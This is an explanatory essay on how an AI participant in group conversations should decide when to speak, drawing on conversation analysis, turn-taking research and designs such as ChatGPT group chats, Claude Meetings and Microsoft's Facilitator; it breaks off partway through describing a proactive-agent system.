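# Norms for an AI participant in multi-party human conversations

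## What changes when an AI joins a conversation among several people?

An AI participant is an AI system that can contribute to a conversation among two or more people as a group member, assistant or facilitator. Companies have put such systems into video meetings, workplace chats and group chats among friends. Most of them run on the same large language models as ordinary chatbots, though a chatbot's job is normally much simpler.

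When one person chats with a chatbot, every message that person writes is for the chatbot and calls for a reply. In a project chat with five colleagues, the designer also has to decide when the chatbot should speak and to whom. One colleague asks another for a file, two of them argue about a date, and somebody makes a joke. Most of these turns (a turn is one speaker's stretch of talk, or one posted message in a text chat) are for someone else, and the AI should stay silent after nearly all of them.

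The two-party habit of answering every message would fit badly in that chat, because the AI would produce half of all the turns. The five people would share the other half, averaging a tenth each, whereas an even split among all six would give everyone a sixth.

Conversation analysis studies how people organise talk so smoothly, using detailed transcripts of recorded interaction. Much of it concerns the floor, the acknowledged right to speak and hold the group's attention at a given moment. People pass the floor to one another with names, glances, pauses and well-timed questions. An AI that works from a plain text transcript gets the names and questions, but none of the glances and little of the timing.

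An AI participant therefore needs a way to decide when to speak, whom to address, and when to defer. Deciding when to speak includes deciding whether to make a proactive contribution, which is one that nobody asked for. The choice of whom to address matters because a remark that helps one member may be irrelevant or embarrassing to the rest. The AI also has to judge when to defer because a person may have a better claim to speak or to make the decision at hand.

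Getting these wrong creates three risks. The AI may dominate, taking a larger share of the talk, or of the influence on the outcome, than the group has reason to grant. It may favour particular members, such as whoever pays for it or talks to it most. It may also set the agenda covertly, influencing which topics and options the group considers, and in what order, without the group's knowledge. Dominance and favouritism can only occur in a group. An AI can steer a single user's thinking too, but in a group the steering also affects people who never asked it anything.

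### Who an utterance is for

The sociologist Erving Goffman thought the everyday terms "speaker" and "hearer" were too crude, and in his essay *Footing* (1979) he divided each into more specific roles. *Participation framework* (Tekin, 2023), an encyclopedia entry for conversation analysts, traces the field's account of participant roles to this essay.

Suppose Ana asks Ben in a meeting whether the budget is final. Chloe sits at the same table, and a technician is fixing the projector behind them. Ana is the speaker, and Ben, whom Ana is asking, is the addressee. Chloe is another ratified participant, someone the group accepts as part of the conversation. Ana expects Chloe to hear the question, though it is meant for Ben. The technician is an overhearer, who can hear the conversation but is not part of it. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) also lists eavesdroppers, who listen secretly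 and on purpose, among Goffman's kinds of hearer. These roles apply to a single utterance, so when Ben answers, Ben becomes the speaker and Ana the addressee.

Whether someone is a ratified participant or an overhearer can depend on the speaker's intention. *On the part of ratified participants* (2014), an article on listeners in multi-party talk, calls a ratified participant whom the speaker is not addressing a "third party". It also counts a seeming bystander as a third party if the speaker means to communicate something to that person. For example, if Ana complains about the projector loudly so that the technician will hear, the technician is a third party.

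A listening AI can occupy any of these positions, and can change position from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) presents a feature that brings the company's AI model Claude into video calls, and gives the example of a user saying, "Claude, start a doc for this plan." The AI is the addressee for that turn. While the team then discusses the plan, the AI is a ratified but unaddressed participant, as it is for most of a meeting. When it posts an answer, it is the speaker.

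But the people in the conversation determine whether the AI counts as ratified. Claude posts a notice in the call's chat when it joins, and Anthropic tells customers to make sure everyone on the call is comfortable with a transcript. A colleague who arrives late and never opens the chat has not accepted the AI's presence. The AI is closer to an overhearer of that colleague's remarks, even if everyone else has welcomed it, and a recorder that someone runs in secret is an eavesdropper.

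Ratified listeners sometimes act on words meant for someone else, and AI systems have begun to do the same. Google (2026) announced in September that Gemini, its assistant in the video service Google Meet, would suggest a co-presenter to whoever is showing slides when another participant says something like "Next slide please." The participant is talking to the presenter, and Gemini, as an unaddressed listener, picks up the phrase and makes its suggestion only to the presenter. A helpful colleague might do much the same, but people generally know which colleagues are listening, and they may not know that a polite request to the presenter also prompts Gemini to act.

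An AI listener also differs from a human one in what it keeps. Claude saves a transcript, a summary and descriptions of what was on the screen, but not the audio. Anyone from the organisation who was invited can open that record, and members of the organisation can share it with each other. The speaker cannot see these later readers, some of whom may not have attended.

Goffman also divided the speaker into the one who voices the words, the one who composed them and the one whose position they express. In ordinary talk, one person usually fills all three roles, but AI-written notes split them. Microsoft's Facilitator, an AI agent for Teams meetings, composes notes that Teams attributes to a participant and not to Facilitator, according to Microsoft's FAQ on its Teams agents. A reader who missed the meeting could easily mistake the software's selection and wording for a colleague's.

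### Four jobs

How hard the three decisions are depends on what the group, or the company that sells the system, has given the AI to do.

A *note-taker* listens and writes a record. It rarely has to decide when to speak and has little chance to dominate the conversation. It still chooses what goes into the summary, which can matter if the group later relies on the summary rather than memory.

An *assistant on call* speaks when someone asks it to. Google launched one, Ask Gemini in Meet, in September 2025, and in May 2026 moved its prompt box to a more prominent corner of the meeting window to make it easier to find (Google, 2026). Because people decide when the assistant speaks, the system only has to recognise a request. This is easy with a prompt box but harder when people talk aloud, because they may mention the assistant without calling on it.

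A *member* contributes on its own judgement, as the people in the group do. It faces all three decisions at nearly every turn, because any turn might be a chance to contribute, though most are not.

A *facilitator* manages the discussion, for example by giving out turns, keeping time or summarising, but does not argue for an outcome. It may say little and still have considerable influence, because it affects what people talk about and for how long. Setting the agenda is part of the job, and is covert only when the group does not know that the AI is doing it or on what grounds.

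Products mix these jobs, and their marketing doesn't reliably show which ones they do. In a December update on Teams, Microsoft (2026) describes AI agents in chats, channels and meetings as "digital teammates", which suggests that they are members. In meetings, though, current systems mostly act as note-takers or assistants on call.

One argument for including an AI in a group conversation is that people otherwise consult one separately. David Petrou, the founder of Continua, whose bot joins existing group chats, described this in Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*. Friends who are planning something each ask ChatGPT alone and report back what it told them, until the conversation is "almost like dueling ChatGPT responses". This private consultation is a form of what Goffman called byplay, side talk among some of the participants that is subordinate to the main conversation. An AI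 in the shared conversation gives everyone the same answer at the same time, and everyone can see who asked for it. However, the AI then has to behave appropriately in a group. Axios noted that most users still preferred to talk to AI alone, and mentioned the "Clippy effect", named after Microsoft's paperclip-shaped office assistant, in which bots interrupt or help too much.

### The systems in use

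OpenAI made the best-known attempt to make an AI a member of a group chat. Its *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot that opened on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later the company extended it to all logged-in users worldwide. A user could invite up to twenty people by link. OpenAI wrote that it had taught ChatGPT "new social behaviors" for group chats. The model followed the conversation and decided from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Anyone could call on it by writing "ChatGPT" in a message. It could also react with an emoji, which takes up almost none of the group's attention.

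OpenAI also made several smaller design choices for group chats that a chat with one user doesn't require. It switched off ChatGPT's memory of what individual users had told it, so that the model would not reveal one member's private history to the others. If someone under 18 took part, the model reduced sensitive content for the whole group. Each response counted toward the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was responding to, and that person's subscription determined which models were available. Two members of one chat could therefore ask the same question and get answers from models of different strength, solely because their subscriptions differed.

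From 9 July 2026, users could no longer create or join group chats in ChatGPT, and existing chats were to continue for a time before becoming read-only, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the product and would keep looking for ways to make ChatGPT more collaborative. It did not say that people disliked the model's behaviour or that few used the feature, and in November it had reported positive early feedback. Neither announcement measures how well ChatGPT judged when to keep quiet, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a model can do this.

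Anthropic chose a more reserved design. The company announced Claude Meetings on 10 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Brings Claude To Google Meet To Tackle Tasks Live* (2026), and published the details two days later. It is in beta for business customers and works only in Google Meet. Claude appears as a visible participant, takes notes, and drafts documents or whiteboards while people talk. Participants can ask it questions aloud or in the chat, and by default it answers in writing. This avoids much of the timing problem, because a written answer does not take up a speaking turn and people can read it when they like.

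Claude also has trouble knowing who is talking to it, a problem one-to-one chatbots don't have. With a person's permission, it can look up information in their connected tools, such as the cost of last year's event. Permission given once normally covers later requests, but when a request comes by voice, Claude asks each time for confirmation of who is speaking. What it finds then goes into the call's chat, where everyone can see it, including people who could not have opened the underlying file.

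By default, Claude stays out of calls that include an invited guest from outside the organisation, and it leaves if an outsider joins partway through. An administrator can change this setting. Claude then posts its notice in the chat on calls with guests but does not reply there, and what the guests say still goes into the notes and transcript. *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet* (Blake, 2026) adds that the notes page stays within the organisation, so guests cannot open a record they contributed to. Users can also pause or remove Claude, or stop it from joining one-on-one calls automatically. *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026) reports that people on the cheaper Team plan can invite Claude unless an administrator objects, while on the Enterprise plan an administrator has to enable it first.

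Microsoft's Facilitator goes furthest towards running the meeting. According to Microsoft's guide, it takes notes and answers anyone who mentions it by name in the chat, but it also does several things unprompted. It looks for an agenda and posts it, or asks participants to define goals if it finds none. It displays the time allotted to each topic, ticks topics off once discussion of them has begun, and warns when the meeting runs over. If people keep mentioning an absent colleague, it tags that colleague in the chat. Only organisers and presenters using the desktop or web version of Teams can switch it on or off during a meeting, so an ordinary attendee who finds it intrusive has to ask one of them.

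These unprompted contributions concern procedure, but Microsoft plans to extend them to substance, and its description of the planned feature has changed. In a product roadmap entry from spring 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that when a question in a meeting goes unanswered, Facilitator would offer to find the answer and wait for someone to select "Yes". In a notice to administrators first sent in June, Microsoft (2026) said Facilitator would search the web and post the answer directly. The company expects such answers less than once per meeting on average, limits them to questions relevant to the discussion, and has postponed the start of the release to February 2027. Although these answers would be infrequent, the later design moves the decision to speak from the people in the meeting to the software, which has to distinguish a question that nobody can answer from one that somebody is still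 thinking about.

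## How do people in a group settle who speaks next?

If Ana asks Ben a question in a meeting and he says nothing for two seconds, the others usually wait for him, but if she asks the whole room, anyone may answer after the same silence. People make this distinction without much thought, and an AI participant has to make it too.

The standard account of how people settle who speaks next comes from *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), still the most cited article in the linguistics journal *Language* (Fitzgerald, 2025). The three sociologists worked from audio recordings of ordinary conversations. They wanted to explain how exactly one person is talking most of the time, and speakers change with hardly any gap or overlap, even though nobody decides beforehand who will speak, in what order or for how long.

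### The rules

A speaker builds a turn out of units, which in English may be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. Units matter because listeners can foresee roughly where each one will end. Someone who hears "Did the library..." knows that a verb is coming and that the question may well end soon after it. Starting to speak entitles a person to one such unit. Its end is a transition-relevance place, where the turn could be complete and another person may properly start. The recordings support this, since people start new turns at these points and not just anywhere in the other person's talk.

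At each such point, the following rules apply in order.

- **Rule 1a.** If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, that person has both the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else has either.
- **Rule 1b.** If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may self-select, which means starting to speak without having been chosen. The first to start gets the turn.
- **Rule 1c.** If nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on, but need not.
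- **Rule 2.** If the current speaker goes on, rules 1a to 1c apply again at the next possible end, and so on until somebody else takes over.

The order prevents collisions. If selection and self-selection had equal force, the person the speaker chose and a quick volunteer would both have a good claim to the same turn. The order also puts people under time pressure. If Ana is speaking and wants to hear from Ben, she has to choose him before the first point where her turn could end, or Chloe may jump in. If Chloe wants to volunteer, she has to start right at that point, or Ana may carry on and pick someone else.

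People usually select the next speaker with a question, an invitation, a complaint or another remark that calls for a particular kind of response, and they show whom it is for with a name or a glance. Addressing someone is not enough to select them. When Ben answers Ana's question, he is addressing Ana, but she is not obliged to speak next, and Chloe may well do so. A speaker who has finished and finds that nobody is starting can still select someone by adding "don't you think, Ben?", which is a late use of rule 1a.

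The first-starter rule has one exception for volunteers. The first starter tends to give way if the second is plainly asking about something they did not hear or understand. Sacks and colleagues quote a case in which one person begins to tell a visitor about something new in the house, but stops when another asks "It does?" about the previous remark.

The rules also explain why silences of the same length mean different things. Silence after a question to Ben is a pause, which the others leave for Ben to end. Silence after a remark that selected nobody is a gap, which people try to keep short. If nobody speaks, the gap becomes a lapse, and the talk stops for a while. In one of the 1974 transcripts, two people chatting about shoes and a sweater fall silent for 14 seconds and later for 90, with no sign that anything is wrong. An AI participant can't tell these cases apart by the length of the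 silence alone and also needs to know what came just before it.

### What group size changes

When two people talk, they alternate, so the order of speakers is fixed and only the length of each turn can vary. A listener who passes up one chance to speak is sure to get another.

In a group of three or more, a listener who stays silent is no longer assured of the next turn. If Ana reaches a point where her turn could end and Chloe says nothing, Ben may start speaking and then ask Ana a question, or Ana may continue and ask Ben one. Anyone who wants to speak therefore has to start at the earliest chance, and speakers who expect this keep their turns short enough to finish them. This pressure is absent in the two-person chats where chatbots developed their habits, because a four-paragraph answer there doesn't take a turn from anyone else.

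With four people, the conversation can split in two. In another of the transcripts, two of five people discuss a new hearing aid while the other three start discussing whether a salami has dried out. A group that wants to stay in one conversation has to spread the turns around, because any two people who haven't spoken for a while can start talking to each other. If an AI will answer whoever speaks to it, three people are enough for a split, because the person the other two are ignoring can talk to the AI.

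Holler, Alday and colleagues (2021), in *Competition Reduces Response Times in Multiparty Conversation*, tested whether people take their turns sooner when a third person is present. They recorded twelve groups of three acquaintances talking freely for twenty minutes, then sent one person out of each group and recorded the remaining two. After questions, the gap before the answer was about the same in both settings, as expected if the questioner had already chosen who would answer. At other changes of speaker, the next turn began on average 151 milliseconds earlier in the groups of three, largely because people overlapped more often. Part of this difference arises because, when two listeners are both about to speak, the recording captures only the faster one. The three-person conversations also always came first, so tiredness could have slowed the pairs, though it should then have slowed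 their answers to questions as well.

The person who spoke just before the current speaker is more likely than anyone else to speak next, which also leaves more people out in larger groups. Sacks and colleagues trace this bias mainly to short questions about what someone has just said, such as "Where?" or "Who?", which hand the turn back to that person without naming them. These questions are one form of repair, which is how people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The previous speaker may also want the turn back to correct a misunderstanding. If two people strictly alternate, they exclude one person in a group of three and three people in a group of five.

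In *How unequal is unequal?*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 245 discussions in which groups of three fourth-graders in mainland China worked on mathematics and reading tasks. On average, a pupil directed 45 per cent of turns to whoever had just spoken and another 45 per cent to the whole group, leaving about a tenth for the third pupil alone, even though the teachers had asked for equal participation beforehand. A pupil addressed individually took the next turn 61 per cent of the time. The other 39 per cent of cases did not necessarily break rule 1a, because a remark can be addressed to someone without calling for a reply.

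Hu and colleagues also simulated groups in which all three members had the same tendencies. Even these groups can end up with unequal shares of the turns, and the expected inequality depends on the number of turns in the discussion. An uneven count in one short meeting is therefore weak evidence that anyone, human or AI, has been keeping others from speaking.

### Timing and overlap

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) tested common claims that some cultures have slow or fast conversation, using ten languages that ranged from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. In all ten, people avoided talking over one another and kept silences short. The gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer averaged 208 milliseconds across the sample, with language averages from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish,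 according to a later overview, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviewed studies of Dutch, English and Swedish, in which the most common interval was about 200 milliseconds for turns of every kind. About 60 per cent of speaker changes had a gap and 40 per cent an overlap, usually a very short one.

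The exact length of the gap between turns is less settled than the general pattern. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites a study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that in recorded conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, about half of the silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds. A voice assistant with a waiting time tuned to English speakers would repeatedly interrupt Garrwa speakers.

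These intervals are too short for people to wait until a turn ends before thinking of a reply. Holler and colleagues point out that just naming a pictured object takes at least 600 milliseconds in the laboratory. Listeners must be preparing their reply while the other person is still talking, and timing it to when they expect the turn to end. If an AI waits for silence before it starts composing a spoken answer, somebody else will often speak first.

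Sometimes two people do start together, or one starts before the other has finished. Much of this causes no trouble. Schegloff, in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation*, published in 2000, sets aside four kinds that people do not treat as competition for the turn:

- a new speaker comes in on the last syllables of a turn that is ending anyway
- a listener says "mm hm" to show that the speaker should continue
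- a listener supplies a word that the speaker is searching for
- people do together what they are supposed to do together, such as laughing or congratulating someone

Outside these cases, when people talk at once, someone has to stop, usually mid-sentence, to keep the conversation orderly. Almost always only two people are involved, however large the group. Either one can stop to restore order, though which one does may matter a great deal to them.

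People settle who speaks next by persisting, talking louder or dropping out. If two people are talking to the same listener, the one the listener looks at often gets the turn. The other may need several attempts to be heard. Schegloff's *Parties and Talking Together* describes a recording from a used furniture store in the Bronx, where two janitors are discussing who broke a window. Mike, who works at the store, tries seven times to tell one of them that the culprit could at least have owned up. He abandons four attempts because someone else is talking and finishes two that nobody responds to, before the last gets an acknowledgement.

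This suggests that an AI with a voice can always be the one to stop when it and a person talk at once, because the conversation works equally well whoever gives way. An AI that cannot see whom people are looking at would often lose the turn anyway. The AI should keep talking through "mm hm" and laughter, however, or it will stop whenever somebody agrees with it.

### An example with four people and an AI

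Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and an AI with a voice are planning a training day. Assume for now that the AI has the same rights as everyone else. It has checked the calendar and found that Thursday is a public holiday.

| What happens | Rule that applies | Who may speak next |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says, "We still need a room." | 1b, then 1c | Ben, Chloe, Dev or the AI, whoever starts first. If nobody does, Ana may go on. |
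| Nobody starts, so Ana goes on: "Ben, did the library reply?" | 2, then 1a | Ben only, who is obliged to answer. |
| Ben thinks for two seconds. | 1a still holds | Ben only. |
| Ben says, "They offered us Thursday." | 1b, then 1c | Ana, Chloe, Dev or the AI. If nobody starts, Ben may go on. |
| The AI begins, "Thursday is", and a moment later Chloe asks, "Which day?" | The exception for questions about hearing, then 1a | The AI gives way. Chloe's question selects Ben. |
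| Ben says, "Thursday." | 1b, then 1c | Ana, Chloe, Dev or the AI. If nobody starts, Ben may go on. |
| Ana starts first and asks the room, "What does it cost?" | 1b, then 1c | Ben, Chloe, Dev or the AI. If nobody starts, Ana may go on. |
| Nobody knows, so Ana adds, "Assistant, can you look it up?" | 2, then 1a | The AI only, which is obliged to answer. |

In these eight moments, the AI has to leave the turn to Ben three times and has to speak once. In the other four, it may speak if it starts quickly enough. Ana and Ben have done most of the talking, as expected from the previous-speaker bias, and Dev has said nothing. Each opening available to the AI was also available to Dev, and only one of the two could have used it.

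The AI has to follow the whole conversation even if it rarely speaks, because it must work out whether each turn selected someone to speak next before it knows whether it may speak. The rules give people the same reason to listen, even when they are bored.

### The floor, and meetings with a chair

Having a turn is not quite the same as having the floor. In *Who's got the floor?*, Edelsky (1981) tried to transcribe five informal committee meetings with the floor holder in the middle of the page and other talk at the sides, but in many stretches could not find a single holder. Edelsky concluded that there were two kinds of floor. On a single floor, one person speaks at a time, turns are long and a few people do most of the talking. On a shared floor, several people develop an idea together or all talk at once, with short, overlapping turns. Men took more and longer turns than women on the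 single floors, but men and women participated equally on the shared ones.

An AI that strictly follows the 1974 rules works well on a single floor. On a shared floor, it would either wait for a clear opening that never comes or deliver a full paragraph while everyone else was speaking in half-sentences. If Edelsky's findings hold more widely, an AI that returned a lively group to one speaker at a time might also favour the people who do well that way.

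In formal meetings, the chair has the right to speak first and again after each other speaker, and can use each of those turns to say who goes next. Sacks and colleagues place such meetings between conversation, in which people allocate one turn at a time, and formal debate, in which the order of all the turns is fixed before anyone speaks. Conversation keeps the most people eligible for the next turn, but it isn't designed to give them equal shares. Fixing the order in advance can equalise the shares, but it makes the talk less spontaneous and turns tend to get longer. So a group that wants everybody heard has a reason to appoint a chair or go round the table rather than rely on good manners alone.

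### What changes in text chat

In text-based group chat, a message is complete when someone posts it, so nobody has to predict when a turn will end. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond What to Say* that an AI agent has to decide at every moment whether to contribute. Of the four rules, the one about selection carries over best to text. "Ben, did the library reply?" still gives Ben a special claim to answer, even if Ben is at lunch. But the others cannot see whether Ben is thinking, typing or away, so they cannot tell how long that claim should last.

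The first-starter rule matters much less when people type, because Chloe and Dev can write at the same time and both messages will appear in full. Nobody can interrupt a long message either, which removes the pressure to be brief. Each turn takes up the group's reading time instead of its speaking time. An AI can post a page of text in the time a person needs to write a sentence, and everyone else then has to read it or scroll past.

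Herring (2010) argues in *Who's Got the Floor in Computer-Mediated Conversation?* that posting a message online is not enough to have the floor. People delete messages unread or stop reading halfway, and some messages get no answer while others set the theme for weeks. Earlier studies of academic mailing lists, including Herring's own, found that men's messages drew more responses on average than women's, although the software let everyone post equally. Only the later replies show whose message held the group's attention. Several discussions can also mix in one chat, because a group that would have split into two conversations at a dinner table stays in the same channel. An answer that arrives ten messages late may then look like a reply to the wrong question.

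The number of messages an AI posts is therefore a poor measure of how much of the floor it has. Five short answers that nobody responds to may matter less than one long proposal that the group discusses all afternoon.

Some developers have nonetheless applied the rules to text. *Who speaks next?* describes AI players that take turns in a murder-mystery discussion game using a method that draws on the 1974 model. Tanaka and colleagues built an agent for Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them. Before it posts, the agent judges whether the next turn is open, its own or another player's. It always takes its own turn. Otherwise, it rates its best idea from 1 to 5 and speaks if the rating reaches 4.0 for an open turn or 4.3 for another player's turn. Rule 1a forbids taking another player's turn, but this agent only needs a higher rating to do so. That may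 suit a game in which silence can get a player eliminated, but the 0.3-point gap is small for a meeting, where answering a question meant for someone else may embarrass that person.

### Does an AI have the same right to start?

Although the rules use words like "right" and "obliged", they describe how people treat one another. People do hold each other to these rules. They complain about interruptions, say "excuse me", and stop when they find themselves talking over someone. This is good evidence of a norm among the people in the recordings, but it doesn't show that the norm extends to a machine, since no machine took part in those conversations. Extending it requires a further reason, and the hardest case is rule 1b, the right to start speaking without being asked.

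A good reason to grant the AI that right is that the group may need information it did not think to ask for. In the example, Ana asks the AI about the price. If the AI could speak only when selected, and only to answer the question, the four might book a room on a public holiday. Sacks and colleagues quote the anthropologist Albert on a society with strict ranks, in which servants and other inferiors were to speak only when spoken to. Such a rule protects the standing of those at the top, but it also keeps what the servants know out of the discussion.

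Another reason to give an AI equal rights is that people already know how to take turns with one another, so they can deal more easily with an AI that follows the same rules than with one that has its own. The 1974 model is also meant to work for any participants. An equal right to start speaking does not guarantee anyone an equal share of the talk, because nobody has to use it.

The appeal to the model's generality is the weakest of these arguments. The model's rules apply to any parties, but they don't specify who counts as one. Schegloff shows that turns belong primarily to parties, which may consist of several people. A couple announcing their news can be one party while they tell it. They are a party because of how people behave at that moment, and an AI's status could shift in the same way. If the AI speaks up for a plan that Ana asked it to prepare, the others may reasonably hear Ana's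 side speaking twice, and an equal right to speak for the AI would then give Ana twice the right of anyone else.

The stronger objection is that an AI could respond much faster than people. Giving the turn to whoever starts first is tolerable among people because they all need time to think of something to say, can prepare only one reply at once, and get tired. An AI could have a relevant remark ready at every possible turn end. It could then win most of the openings without breaking any norm, and the previous-speaker bias would return the turn to it whenever somebody asked what it meant. Dev, who was already slow to get a word in among four people, would take even longer with an AI as the fifth participant.

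The participants also have different things at stake. The psychologist Robert Bales, whom Sacks and colleagues cite, argued that taking up speaking time in a small group is an exercise of power over the other members, because it uses their time and attention. People accept this from each other partly because they will each have to live with what the group decides. Dev, unlike the AI, has to attend the training day. If the AI misses a turn, the group goes without a piece of information, whereas Dev may also lose a say in the matter by missing one.

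It is also normal for people to have unequal rights to start speaking. A witness in court cannot speak whenever there is a pause, and a committee member may have to wait for the chair to call on them. Groups accept such limits when they serve the purpose of the meeting, so limiting an AI's right to start speaking does not need a new principle.

On balance, the duties in the rules carry over to an AI more easily than the rights do. The duties to answer questions addressed to it and to leave Ben's question to Ben protect the people in the conversation, whatever one thinks of the AI's standing. A right for the AI to speak unasked has to be justified by how much that helps the group, which supports a weaker right than people have.

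One way to weaken it would be to let the AI start only when no person does. In the example, the AI would have kept quiet after Ben first mentioned Thursday, while Chloe, Ben and Ana took the next three turns. It could then have mentioned the holiday when nobody could answer the question about the price, which would still have been in time. In a faster conversation, with people competing for every turn, such an opening might not come until the group had booked the room, so the AI would need permission to speak sooner when a mistake is about to become expensive. Waiting is easier in text chat, where other people's messages don't stop the AI from posting, and a remark about the holiday is still useful ten minutes later if nobody has booked the room.

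## How can an AI decide whether to speak without being asked?

If an AI may speak unasked only when that helps the group, it first has to estimate how much speaking would help. The AI in the training-day example knows that Thursday is a public holiday. It doesn't know whether the others have noticed or are about to drop Thursday for another reason, so it can't be sure that anyone wants to hear about it.

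### The threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz (1999), gives a rule for when a program should act if it is unsure what the user wants. Horvitz's program LookOut checked each email that a user opened and could bring up the calendar if the message seemed to be about a meeting. After training on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, LookOut estimated from a message's wording how likely the user was to want this. It acted only if acting had a higher expected value than doing nothing.

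The same comparison works for a remark in a group. Let p be the probability that the group wants the remark. Let b be the net gain from making it, compared with staying silent, if the group does want it, and c the net cost if the group doesn't. Speaking beats silence when

p × b − (1 − p) × c > 0,

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + b).

Suppose an unwanted remark wastes 1 unit of each listener's time and attention, and a wanted one is worth 6 units in total. With one listener, c is 1 and the threshold is 1/7, or about 14 per cent, so a chatbot with a single user should volunteer some remarks that the user probably doesn't want. With five listeners, c is 5 and the threshold rises to 5/11, or about 45 per cent.

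The threshold rises because the gain stays at 6 while the loss grows with the group. If all five people would gain 6 each, b is 30 and the threshold falls back to 1/7. A warning about a public holiday may fit this case, since it affects everyone who plans to come. If only one person gains 6 and the other four lose 1 each, b is 2 and the threshold is 5/7. The AI would then usually do better to send that person a private message.

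These sums leave out some harms that are hard to quantify, such as the chance to speak that a quiet member like Dev may lose. The tenth unprompted remark in a meeting probably annoys people more than the first, so an AI that assesses each remark separately can follow the rule and still talk far too much.

Horvitz also considered asking first. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted remark, but asking first makes a wanted remark a little less valuable. Suppose that, in the group of five, asking "Shall I check that date?" does 2 units of harm in total if nobody is interested, and lowers the value of a wanted remark from 6 to 4. The AI should then stay silent if p is below 1/3, ask if p is between 1/3 and 3/5, and speak directly if p is higher. Microsoft's original plan for Facilitator, to offer to find an answer when a question in a meeting goes unanswered, suits the middle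 range. Its later plan, to post the answer directly, makes sense only if the estimated chance that people want one is fairly high.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares speaking now with never speaking, but an AI can often make the same remark later. Each contribution has an acceptable window, the range of turns in which a participant would welcome it. The first turn in that range isn't necessarily the best.

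In the same group of five, a remark that the group is as likely to want as not is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 if the AI makes it now, so the rule allows it. But suppose the next three turns will show whether anyone wants the remark, and the delay lowers its value from 6 to 5. If the AI waits and speaks only if the remark is wanted, waiting is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, five times as much as speaking now.

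The AI may miss its chance by waiting, for example if Ana books the room in the meantime. In this example, waiting is still better unless the risk of that is above 80 per cent. If p were 0.9, speaking now would be worth 4.9 and waiting at most 4.5, because there would be little left to find out. Waiting is therefore most useful when the AI is unsure and a mistake is not imminent. It also gives somebody else time to make the point, so the AI may not need to speak.

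LookOut waited longer to offer help with the calendar when an email was longer, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time on long emails before they were ready for help. In a group, the right delay depends on what several people are about to say, which is much harder to predict.

### Rules for taking the floor

The best-known designs for group conversation replace direct estimates of b and c with something easier to obtain, such as hand-written rules, a yes-or-no answer from a language model, or a score.

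*Facilitating Multiparty Dialog with Gaze, Gesture, and Speech* (Bohus and Horvitz, 2010) describes a rule-based system, a kiosk with an animated head that ran a quiz for two or three players. It used a camera and four microphones to infer who was speaking, to whom, and who had the floor. It treated a person with the floor as either holding or releasing it, and everyone else as either trying to take it or observing. The floor changed hands only when one participant released it and another took it.

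The system spoke when a player released the floor to it, so it could listen while two players discussed an answer and wait until one of them turned back to it. It used a time limit to decide when to step in, rather than scoring its remarks. If one player had passed the floor to another, who stayed silent for more than 3.5 seconds, the system asked for the correct answer.

In a study with 60 people, the player an animated head was looking at replied first 66 per cent of the time in two-player games (50 per cent by chance) and 47 per cent of the time in three-player games (33 per cent by chance). Almost all of this effect came from requests to confirm an answer. After quiz questions, the figures were close to chance, probably because whoever knew the answer spoke up.

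Rules like these work for a quizmaster, who always has a next line and a clear reason to deliver it, but they don't help an AI judge whether to mention a public holiday that nobody asked about. Bohus and Horvitz noted that developers could easily add a policy for taking the floor from someone else. Even with such a policy, the AI would still need a way to judge which remarks justify doing so.

### Deciding before writing

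An AI can use a language model to decide directly whether to speak. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an agent that does this in Mafia, a game of hidden roles, which people played by text chat. The agent repeatedly prompts a language model to decide whether to post, based on the messages so far and their timing, the current time and who is still playing. If the model decides to speak, a second call to it writes the message. The agent then waits about one second per word, to imitate typing.

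This design sets the threshold for speaking through instructions rather than a number. If the agent has posted little for the size of the group, the instructions encourage it to say more. If it has posted a lot, they tell it to listen more and speak only if necessary.

The agent joined 21 games with 7 to 12 players each. It posted 4.3 messages per daytime discussion, against 4.5 for a human player, and the gaps between its messages were similar to people's. The players knew that one of them was an AI, but they guessed which one correctly only 59.6 per cent of the time. However, the agent's messages averaged 10.7 words, against 4.2 for people, so it wrote more than twice as much text as a typical player.

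Aiming for an average number of messages makes sense in Mafia, where the other players were most likely to vote out whoever talked most, and silence can also look suspicious. In a meeting, it would push a quiet AI to speak even if it had nothing useful to add. As Tanaka and colleagues point out, the decision also ignores what the AI would say. The model can't estimate the benefit of a remark it hasn't written. Eckhaus and colleagues used a small model. A larger one might judge the mood of a chat better, but it would have the same problem. Eckhaus and colleagues suggest that future agents could write a candidate message first and then decide whether to send it.

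### Scoring a remark before making it

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose design began with a study of why people speak up or hold back. In the study, 24 people chatted on Slack in groups of three, then went through the transcripts and explained each moment when they had considered saying something. Relevance was the most common consideration. The others were filling a gap in what the group knew, the expected effect of the remark, urgency, coherence, originality, balance between the speakers, and whether others were already active.

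These eight considerations became the criteria for an AI that privately drafts ideas for what to say, which Liu and colleagues call thoughts. The system works as follows:

1. A new message, or ten seconds without one, starts the process.
2. The system retrieves stored facts and earlier thoughts that are close in meaning to the latest message.
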